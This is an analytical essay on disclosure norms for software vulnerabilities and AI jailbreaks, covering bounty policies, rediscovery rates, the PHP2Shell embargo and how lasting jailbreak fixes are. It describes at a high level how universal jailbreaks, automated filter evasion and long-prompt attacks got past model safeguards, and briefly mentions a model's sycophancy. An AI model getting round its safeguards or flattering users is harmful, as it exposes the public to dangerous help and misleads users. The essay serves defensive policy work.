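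xAI, the company behind the Grok models, became SpaceXAI after SpaceX absorbed it. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reports that Musk renamed it SpaceXSI in October. Under its old name, xAI classed jailbreaks as "model safety issues" and directed them to a safety mailbox, separate from its paid bounty. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that mailbox a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company's current page, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, advertises a bounty for security issues and does not mention jailbreaks.

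Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that these problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They say some methods let a maker block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. For instance, a maker could have another model write many variants of a reported attack and train a filter on all of them. The essay gives no figures for how well this works.

The reply does show that the argument from unfixability confuses being unable to prevent every jailbreak with being unable to fix a particular one. Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", but that includes jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet, and a finder reports a specific one. Software companies can't rule out all future bugs either, and they still repair the ones they hear about. If a few examples help a maker block related attacks, a report that supplies them is worth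 having.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes a middle position. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, divides what its researchers find into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
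2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful help from it.
3. A specific technical fix exists, and the maker could feasibly apply it.

This category covers conventional security flaws and a "small minority" of safeguard failures, namely universal jailbreaks and failures involving the most serious subjects, such as biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the maker about these first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the maker is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. It may also tell other companies whose models may share the flaw.

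Most problems with a model's behaviour, including manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in distress, fall into the other category. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the model's maker before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the maker is likely to apply it before publication, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely stop people from choosing a safer product.

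### Three flaws under the test

**Another user's data.** In December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, who runs a security firm, found that users of Meta's AI chatbot could see other people's private prompts and the answers to them. Whittaker (2025) reports in *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* that Hodkasia told Meta privately, and that Meta fixed the bug 29 days later and paid him $10,000. All three of Transluce's conditions hold even though the product was an AI model, because everyone agrees that strangers should not read private prompts, a blackmailer could use them, and Meta had a fix. The repair also took less than half of the 60 days.

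Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak that reliably gets a commercial chatbot to give instructions for making a chemical weapon. Hardly anyone would call that desirable. The harm condition depends on whether the instructions are accurate and go beyond what a search engine returns, so the finder may need an expert to check them. It is doubtful whether the fix condition is met, because the maker can block the reported attack without being sure of blocking its variants. Transluce's policy nevertheless lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so Transluce would tell the maker first and wait up to 60 days. It could then publish that the jailbreak existed, without including the instructions or the prompts that produced them.

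Transluce lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a behavioural flaw. People disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins, and a criminal gains little from either. The flaw can sometimes be fixed, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days after users complained publicly that it flattered them. But the people at risk are the model's users, who can discount its praise or change products once they know, so Transluce would have little reason to keep the finding from them while the maker worked on it.

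### Reporting what nobody can fix

A private report is useful even when there is no fix to wait for. The model's maker can search its records for customers using the same method, close their accounts, monitor the affected subject more closely, or hold back a feature that would make the attack more dangerous. Matt Blaze's master-key method had no simple fix either, and the lock trade still heard about it before the public did.

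The lack of a discrete fix therefore weakens the reason to delay publication, but finders still have a duty to report a jailbreak if the maker would learn something new about a serious harm. This duty does not cover trivial cases, such as a new way to make a chatbot swear.

The finder may still have reason not to publish everything at once, since a working attack that nobody can block stays useful to attackers for as long as the model is in service. The finder can announce the jailbreak but withhold the prompts indefinitely. Transluce's policy allows this, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody could feasibly patch.

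If a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, a finder who posts one online has broken no norm, yet makers that exclude jailbreaks plainly want some of them kept quiet. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public bounty but runs private campaigns on biological risks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it requires participants to keep everything they find secret. A company that declines to receive reports of a flaw has a weak claim to hear about it before the public does.

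Transluce's definition has the same problem. It requires a security vulnerability to have a feasible fix, so a universal jailbreak of an open-weight model would seem to belong in the same category as flattery, where advance notice is optional. The exception for dangerous information would probably still keep the details private, but the category would be odd for one of the most serious flaws a finder could report. It would be simpler to classify flaws by the harm they allow, and to use the likelihood of a fix only to decide when to publish and in how much detail.

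## How often two people find the same flaw

How long a finder should keep a flaw private depends partly on how soon somebody else will find it. The four positions rest on different guesses about this. People who publish openly think attackers already have the flaw or soon will. Supporters of coordinated disclosure expect a second discovery to be unlikely during the weeks or months a repair takes, while supporters of indefinite secrecy need it to stay unlikely for years. The question also matters to companies that exclude jailbreaks from their programmes, because a jailbreak's urgency depends on how many other people have it.

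### A simple model

Suppose that other people discover a flaw at a constant average rate λ, so that the chance of discovery is the same every day, whatever has happened before. The chance that nobody else finds the flaw within T days is then exp(−λT), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance that at least one other person finds it is

1 − exp(−λT).

Studies of rediscovery usually report the share of flaws that somebody else finds within a year. If that share is 5.7 per cent, the rediscovery rate λ is about 0.059 a year, and the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 1.4 per cent. The table adds two other rates. The yearly rates are close to figures published in 2017. The last row is a hypothetical case in which search tools are so good and so common that a second finder turns up after 30 days on average.

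| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Average wait of 30 days | 63% | 86% | 95% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements, but they show how much the chance of a second find depends on λ. At 5.7 per cent a year, a second person finds the flaw during a 90-day embargo about one time in seventy. If the second find takes 30 days on average, it nearly always happens within the 90 days, and for most flaws it happens even within a 30-day embargo. The shorter embargo helps more than that suggests, because users are in danger only while another finder knows about the unfixed flaw. If the fix arrives on the last day, that period averages about 61 days under the 90-day embargo and 11 days under the 30-day one.

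Keeping a flaw secret with no set disclosure date works poorly even at the lowest rate of rediscovery. At 5.7 per cent a year, there is a 44 per cent chance that someone else will find the flaw within ten years.

The model overstates the risk in one respect, since many second finders are researchers who will also report the flaw. If one finder in ten is hostile, the rate of hostile rediscovery is a tenth of λ, and the 95 per cent in the table falls to 26 per cent.

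Finders use the same tools, read the same research and look in the same places, so their discoveries cluster. When a new tool comes out, several people may find the same flaw within days, while a flaw that the tool misses may stay hidden for years. A yearly average therefore understates the chance of rediscovery at the beginning, when an embargo is in force.

### Counting duplicates before AI

Researchers first argued about rediscovery in order to decide whether reporting flaws did any good at all. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared a finder who reports a flaw with one who says nothing. If the finder reports it, the maker publishes the flaw together with a fix, and attackers then break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the finder says nothing, an attacker may discover the flaw later, with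 probability p. Users then suffer a period of secret attacks, which costs C_priv, followed by the same public phase. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

For example, if secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if rediscovery is more than 80 per cent likely.

Rescorla thought two people were far less likely than that to find the same flaw. He assumed that every flaw in a program is equally likely to be found next. He then fitted statistical models to the records of four operating systems and saw no clear sign that any was running out of flaws. If the supply is nearly endless, two people will seldom find the same one. He admitted that the argument would fail if people found flaws in a set order, because a second person would then find each flaw soon after the first.

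The next year, Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, checked this against Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credited several people with finding the same flaw. He used the finders' reports and emails to confirm that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders. In one case two reports arrived nine days apart, and in another three people reported the same flaw within nine weeks. Microsoft usually patched flaws in less than three months, so for most of them there was little time for a second report.

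Ozment also explained why discovery might not be random. People use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When somebody describes a new type of mistake, others look for it in popular products. The sample of fourteen cases was small, and all of the finders reported to Microsoft, so the count doesn't directly measure how often attackers find the same flaws. It was still enough to show that Rescorla could not treat rediscovery as negligible.

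Two larger studies appeared in 2017 and seemed to disagree. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, covers 207 flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years and mostly kept secret. Ablon and Bogart thought this collection resembled what a capable government might hold. The collision rate, meaning the share of flaws that others independently discovered and disclosed in a given period, was about 5.7 per cent over a year and less than 1 per cent over 90 days. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public. Ablon and Bogart concluded that an organisation that wants to use flaws as well as defend against them might reasonably keep some secret.

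Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates in the records of four widely used products. They looked mostly at flaws that the makers had rated high or critical, and counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate. The rate was 21.9 per cent for Android, 14.0 for Firefox, 10.8 for Chrome and 3.5 for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is based on only 57 flaws and on incomplete records, which list just one of Heartbleed's two finders.

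Duplicates are easy to miscount. The first version of a study by Herr and his co-authors, from July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 per cent, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates that October after noticing that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own fuzzer filing the same flaw twice, or from one person reporting it repeatedly.

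A constant rate of rediscovery can fit the timing data badly. If Android's 21.9 per cent had accumulated at a constant rate over a year, about 5.9 per cent of the flaws would have had a second finder after 90 days. The actual figure was 20.2 per cent. For Chrome it was 9.5 per cent, against a predicted 2.8. Some of the later flattening is an artefact, because few people report a flaw once the fix is out. But that can only hide late discoveries, so the high early figures are real.

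The RAND and Harvard figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw that skilled people had kept secret later became public. Those flaws were chosen for use in attacks, so they were probably harder to find than most. Herr's group looked at popular products whose makers pay for reports, and measured how often a second person reports a flaw while the maker is fixing it. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, also suggest that easier flaws have more duplicates. Herr and colleagues report that 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws reported through Bugcrowd had duplicates, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two grades.

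The Harvard numbers more closely match the situation of a finder deciding on an embargo. Neither study could include attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, so both probably understate the danger.

### Same tools, same day

People did most of the searching behind those figures, some with the help of fuzzers. By 2026 many finders were asking AI models to read the code, and the Linux kernel project was the first maker to say publicly how this affected rediscovery. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* cites Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week in 2024. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them valid.

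In May the Linux kernel developers updated *Security bugs*, their instructions for bug reporters, to reflect their experience that bugs found with AI help "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools" in a release note reprinted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

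If that were true of every such bug, the average wait for a second finder would be hours, and even the estimate in the bottom row of the table would be far too optimistic. But the developers gave no count. They notice duplicates because duplicates waste their time, and they don't comment on bugs that only one person reports. The kernel is also among the most closely studied programs in the world, while an obscure program may have only one person looking at it.

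Anthropic has a much larger set of records, but they don't establish the rate either. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Its total of confirmed findings includes real bugs that others had already reported, but doesn't count them separately. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company had just lowered some totals because many of its findings duplicated one another. These duplicates don't count as rediscovery, just as it doesn't count when Google's fuzzer files a flaw twice. But they hint that models return to the same flaws, and a rival's models might do so too.

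VulnCheck, a security company, describes a bug that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. TechRadar mentions an academic paper, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, in which publicly available models such as GPT-5.5 found some of the same flaws as Mythos, Anthropic's more powerful model. The models worked under controlled conditions, which may be easier than searching a large program without knowing whether it contains a flaw. Still, the result suggests that even someone with a better model than everyone else will not be the only one able to find a flaw for long.

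There is good reason to think rediscovery has become more common, at least in popular open-source software, but there is no published rate to compare with the 2017 figure of 12.7 per cent.

### Three answers to the same fact

The kernel developers, Project Zero and Anthropic all accept that rediscovery is rising. They have drawn different conclusions about how long to wait.

| Policy | When the flaw becomes public | What stays private for longer |
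|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, for bugs found with AI | At once | Code that reproduces the bug |
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Nothing |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | After 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Full technical details, until 30 days after a patch |

Torvalds proposed the kernel's rule on 6 May. Peisach (2026) quotes the exchange in *Documentation* in order to object to it. Torvalds argued that a bug somebody finds with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not a secret. He made an exception for special hardware and the resources of a nation state, so the argument does not cover a flaw that only an unreleased model can find. He also argued that people who write to a private list cannot see one another's reports, so they keep sending the same ones, and the developers spend their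 days explaining that they have already fixed the bug.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed after two months of duplicate reports. He added that AI companies train on what their models write, and that this makes any finding public. This argument is weaker, because an attacker can't simply look up a sentence in a model's training data.

Joshua Peisach, the developer who objected, accepted that anyone could find such a bug. But he pointed out that this had always been true of open-source code, and that few people may know about a bug until an announcement brings it to everyone's attention. His example was Dirty Frag, a flaw that became public with its own website before there was a patch. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a limited number of bugs.

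Peisach is right that a flaw can be findable without having been found, and the rule depends on how often findable flaws are found. The kernel developers say that in their experience this happens within a day. If so, an announcement gives attackers little that they could not have learned already, and it brings in more people to write and test the fix. The developers also ask finders to mention that they have code that triggers a bug, but not to post it. This protects users less than it once did because, as the developers note, AI tools can often produce such code. Withholding it mostly hinders attackers who have no such tools.

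The rule has exceptions. The Linux kernel documentation advises anyone unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security list to report it privately. If a bug is not yet public, the developers may delay releasing a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases.

Project Zero still thinks waiting before disclosure helps, though less than before. Under the policy it announced on 13 November 2026, the waiting period starts when the team reports a flaw and ends on a fixed date. The team has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for installing a fix, along with most of its exceptions. Silvanovich explains that AI has raised the risk of several parties finding the same bug and made it quicker to work out an attack from a patch. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

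Project Zero shortened its disclosure deadline in stages, rather than going straight to 30 days, to give makers time to improve. It had consulted the makers that receive the most reports from it, and they gave three reasons for caution. Many of them could not yet repair flaws within 30 days, so the shorter deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Engineers might also rush to fix whatever Project Zero had reported while more dangerous flaws waited. Finally, a maker that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

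Given the makers' first worry, a shorter deadline is worthwhile only if it speeds up the repair or if attackers were about to find the flaw anyway.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came out three days later. It argues that older rules were based on the assumption that people wrote the fixes and that a second discovery was unlikely. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figure. If a maintainer does not reply, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will allow more time for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days.

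Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws than minor ones, while Project Zero gives the same time for all flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The Bugcrowd figures suggest that severity may slightly affect that likelihood, since the worst flaws attract fewer duplicate reports. Even if all flaws are equally likely to be found again, a second finder does more damage with a worse one, which is a reason to set a shorter deadline. But a shorter deadline gives the maker less time for the repairs where a mistake would do the most harm.

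It is doubtful that makers can keep up. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by early November. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629. Many of the reports were recent, so the rest may still be fixed. But Anthropic had not published some serious flaws even after the old 90-day limit passed, and a deadline that the finder does not enforce puts little pressure on maintainers. Anthropic has now given the maintainers of those flaws another 30 days, though Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long.

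Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and will include a patch or workaround where it can. The new limits do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service.

The three policies partly reflect who wrote them. The kernel developers make the product themselves, so they can choose not to keep its flaws secret and can start on a fix the same hour. Project Zero and Anthropic mostly report flaws to other developers, some of whom are volunteers working alone.

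### Finding the same jailbreak, or another one

All of this evidence concerns software. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often two people report the same jailbreak. But researchers have measured how hard it is to find any jailbreak, and the difficulty varies enormously between models.

Universal jailbreaks are easy to find in some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Other people can use the same techniques, so anyone who finds such a jailbreak in either of those two models can't safely assume that few others will find it.

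Other models have resisted attack for much longer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test of a prototype that filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded by the programme's standard. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be sold. When Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

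Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was taking more effort. For one kind of biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Seven hours is a serious obstacle to a casual user but only a minor one to an organised group.

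Automation may make such flaws even easier to find. In February 2026 researchers at the same institute described a program that could find ways past the filters of Anthropic and OpenAI models without inside knowledge of them. The search set off the filters many times before it succeeded, so a company that watches for such bursts may be able to close the account first. A private search on an open-weight model gives the company no such warning, but what it finds may not work on the company's own model.

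Long testing before a launch is good evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exist. Anthropic's Fable 5 had thousands of hours of testing before release, and reports of a narrow jailbreak still emerged within days.

The rate of rediscovery also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Two people who report a software bug can usually point to the same lines of code, but two people who jailbreak a chatbot may use quite different methods to get the same instructions for a weapon. If a model has a hundred jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, the chance that a second finder's first success matches the first finder's is 1 per cent. Anyone who tries can get the instructions, but an embargo could still look safe because people rarely find the same jailbreak. Rescorla's idea of an endless supply of flaws fitted Microsoft's software poorly, but it may fit a weakly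 guarded model rather well.

In practice matches are probably more common than that, because people try the best-known techniques first. Many of the jailbreaks may also be variations on a few ideas. A useful test of whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw is whether one repair stops both. Herr and his co-authors similarly allowed closely related bugs to count as the same one. By this test, hundreds of combinations of public techniques might count as only a handful of flaws, if the maker's training or filters cover the whole family. Whenever a new jailbreak is reported, makers could check whether their last repair already blocks it. Publishing the results would provide the missing rediscovery rate.

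An embargo makes most sense for the models that are hardest to break. If a model has only a few jailbreaks and each takes skilled people many hours to find, attackers would struggle to replace one that is kept private, and fixing it removes much of what they could use. Keeping one jailbreak private protects hardly anyone when the model has hundreds, even if nobody else ever finds that one. The finder can still leave out the working prompt, but has little reason to delay telling the public how easily the model can be jailbroken.

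## Whether a flaw can be fixed before it is used

The rate of rediscovery limits how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. But secrecy only helps if someone uses that time to make a fix and users then receive it.

### Three delays

A maker needs time to produce a fix, and users need time to install it. Once the maker releases the fix, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out the flaw from what changed. This takes attackers time too, but users who haven't updated by then are open to attack.

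If a user installs a fix I days after its release, and an attacker needs A days to turn the fix into a working attack, the user is exposed to that attacker for I − A days, or not at all if I is smaller than A. A company that takes 15 days to update is safe from an attacker who needs 20. If AI tools cut the attacker's work to one day, the same company is exposed for 14 days, even though it still updates in 15.

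An embargo doesn't change this sum, because it covers only the time before the fix is released. During that time the danger comes from people who found the flaw on their own or heard about it from someone who knew. The maker can use the embargo to speed up installation by sending the fix early to the companies that package and distribute its software, but then more people have to keep the secret. It can also withhold the technical details for a while after the release, as Project Zero did until November 2026.

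### PHP in October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70 per cent of websites. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

PHP's developers had seen signs of one of these flaws two years earlier. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP for two months, but its budget covered only the most critical code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed a problem the auditors had not reported. PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request used up its allowance at the wrong moment.

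The developers suspected that someone could exploit this but found no way to do it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes several repairs they considered. Each risked breaking older programs, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing many add-on authors to change their code. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

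The developers had found the flaw themselves, so no outsider was waiting to publish it and they had no deadline. A report through CERT/CC would have set a deadline of 45 days, and one from Project Zero would have set a deadline of 90.

The table gives the main events of 2026. It combines the Foundation's account with Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). Amazon's observation comes from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Times are in UTC.

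| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif, a security firm, starts an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | A Calif researcher reports a way to run code through the memory flaw; OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, a cloud security company, reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a company that distributes PHP, finds the flaw with an AI model |
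| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start to circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes builds that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, much as the Linux kernel developers had described. However, Calif and OpenAI may have been using the same tools. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the programme gave projects like PHP access to OpenAI's restricted security models.

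By October, close to 100 vendors were preparing for a joint release on the 22nd. On the 20th, a user of the Hacker News forum posted about the flaws and the coming announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later apologised and claimed not to have known about any embargo, and that other people were leaking too. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) reports that the security company watchTowr then confirmed the flaws were real. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The Foundation moved the release a day earlier and said it could not go sooner because distributors were still packaging the fix (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

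Chainguard released the fixed builds without waiting. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he did so because his company had found the flaw so easily, so much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, who sits on the Foundation's board, replied that those vendors had seen only people probing and failing. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Barnes, who runs news sites for PHP developers, sided with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end one.

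Nobody has shown that attackers, who already had the leaked details, learned anything from Chainguard's builds in those six hours. Lorenc's point about how easy the flaw was to find deserves more weight. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the flaw with its own tools, an AI model and a basic prompt. This supports RFPolicy's old warning against announcing a problem without its details, at least where other finders have good tools.

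Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, some of them before the fix came out. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. These shutdowns were expensive, but users could carry them out without a fix, as long as someone had told them about the flaw.

### How much exploitation followed

Accounts of the attacks differ mainly because some count attempts and others count successful break-ins.

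Amazon recorded the earliest attempt on 17 October, which Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, treats as the beginning of exploitation. Because it came three days before the leak, the person behind it may have found the flaw independently, heard about it from one of the many companies in the embargo, or even been testing a defence. The secret had probably spread by then, but the attempt doesn't show that an attack worked.

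Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that attack attempts then rose quickly. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Constantin also reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no attack succeed.

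CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) dates its first blocked request to 10:37 on 21 October. But the security company had switched on its detection rule only 24 minutes earlier, so the attacks may have begun before then. Over five days, CrowdSec saw requests from 1,187 internet addresses, half of which sent just one. The known attack methods need several requests to the same server, so most of these visitors were looking for vulnerable machines or trying code that didn't work.

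On 23 October, Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, still found no confirmed break-in. The same day, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an intrusion at a European government agency to the flaws. It withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruder got in.

The first solid evidence that attackers had succeeded came from decoy servers. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 occasions on which an attacker gained control of one, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. His setup made the attack easier, so this proved that the attack could work but not that it would work on most websites. On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are using. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell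 Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the extent of the damage remained unclear.

Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government. The report doesn't contradict the officials who had seen nothing on 22 October, because it came later. It needs more caution than the decoy evidence, because Unit 42 had just shown how easily investigators can blame the wrong flaw for a real intrusion.

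In November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carried a headline about an exploit that "ravages servers", which goes well beyond the October evidence. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Most likely, many people tried to exploit the flaw, a few succeeded, and the mass break-in that defenders feared had not happened by late October.

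One reason was that the attack was harder than expected. Public attack code did not work on a default installation. But one security start-up said it had built a working attack in less than a day, and another company, Trail of Bits, said it had a private one that worked on ordinary configurations. The delay was therefore about a day for some skilled teams and more than a week for most other attackers. Defenders can't rely on that gap, because it would close once someone posted a reliable tool online.

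### What another date would have changed

PHP released its fix 71 days after Calif's report. Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws would have expired on 10 September, CERT/CC's 45-day limit on 25 September, and the 60-day limit that Project Zero will use from February 2027 on 10 October. Under any of these limits, the flaw would have become public before there was a fix to install, although PHP might have qualified for the exception Anthropic makes for systems that are hard to update.

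A shorter deadline probably would not have brought the fix forward much in 2026. From 11 August the repair was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. A deadline would have been more useful in 2024, when the developers had several possible repairs and nothing forcing them to choose one. AI tools for writing attacks were also much weaker then.

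Publication in August would have given attackers ten weeks with an unrepaired flaw in most of the web, and somebody would probably have published a reliable attack in that time. It would also have helped defenders write filters. CrowdSec used the leaked details to write one that recognised the attack and blocked it before it reached PHP, and had it running within a day. But such a filter protects only the servers that use it, and it may miss a reworded attack.

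Keeping to 22 October would have given distributors one more day to prepare, which might have spared operators some confusion. InfoQ reports that they spent the 21st working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. A much longer embargo seems less attractive, because word of the flaw was already getting out. It also would not have helped the systems that may never get the fix. The PHP project fixed only version 8.2 and later. One analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the project no longer supports. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

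A PHP fix reaches even supported servers more slowly than a browser update reaches a laptop, as Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, discussed in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Distributors package the fix, and administrators then install it and restart the programs that use PHP. Some companies had also built PHP into their own products, and Cisco and Oracle were still adding to their lists of affected products on 26 October.

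Another serious PHP flaw, by contrast, became public before it was fixed. Somebody published it two days after the October release, and the developers were still preparing a fix on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Users therefore had no official fix for almost four weeks after the flaw became public. A count of successful attacks on it would be the best available test of what the PHP2Shell embargo achieved, but nobody seems to have published one.

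### Hosted models and downloaded ones

When an AI company runs a model on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that an American government centre had found an attack that could take over ChatGPT Agent sessions and worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. These were partly conventional security bugs, so a jailbreak might have taken longer to fix, but the fix would have reached users just as fast. The patch gap isn't always zero, since a maker may offer older models or sell access through other companies, but it is far shorter than PHP's.

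Attackers also learn less from the repair of a hosted model, because nobody outside the company can compare its old filters with its new ones. An attacker has to send requests to see which ones the model now refuses, and the company can watch for that. So the delay that matters after such a fix is the time it takes someone to find a way around it.

The maker of an open-weight model can't recall it. The maker can publish a safer version, but people who want harmful help have every reason to keep the old one. This is worse than an unpatched PHP server or a hotel lock that someone has to replace by hand, because the owner of a server or a lock usually wants the repair, while the person who would have to install the safer model may be the attacker.

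Companies that offer an open-weight model as a service can still add their own filters, so reporting a flaw to them privately may help their customers, but it won't fix the flaw in copies on other people's computers.

Makers can do more before they release the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from a model's training data instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the model on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with ordinary safeguards, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The models were also small, and the approach cannot help once a model with the knowledge is in circulation.

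### How long a jailbreak fix lasts

Whether it helps to give the maker of a hosted model time to fix a flaw depends on how well the fix holds. There is good evidence that a maker can block a particular method of attack. In April 2024 Anthropic described its attempts to fix a jailbreak that relied on very long prompts. Training the model to refuse only forced the attacker to use a longer prompt. A filter that examined and altered prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. But that result covers only one method, and an attacker could use another.

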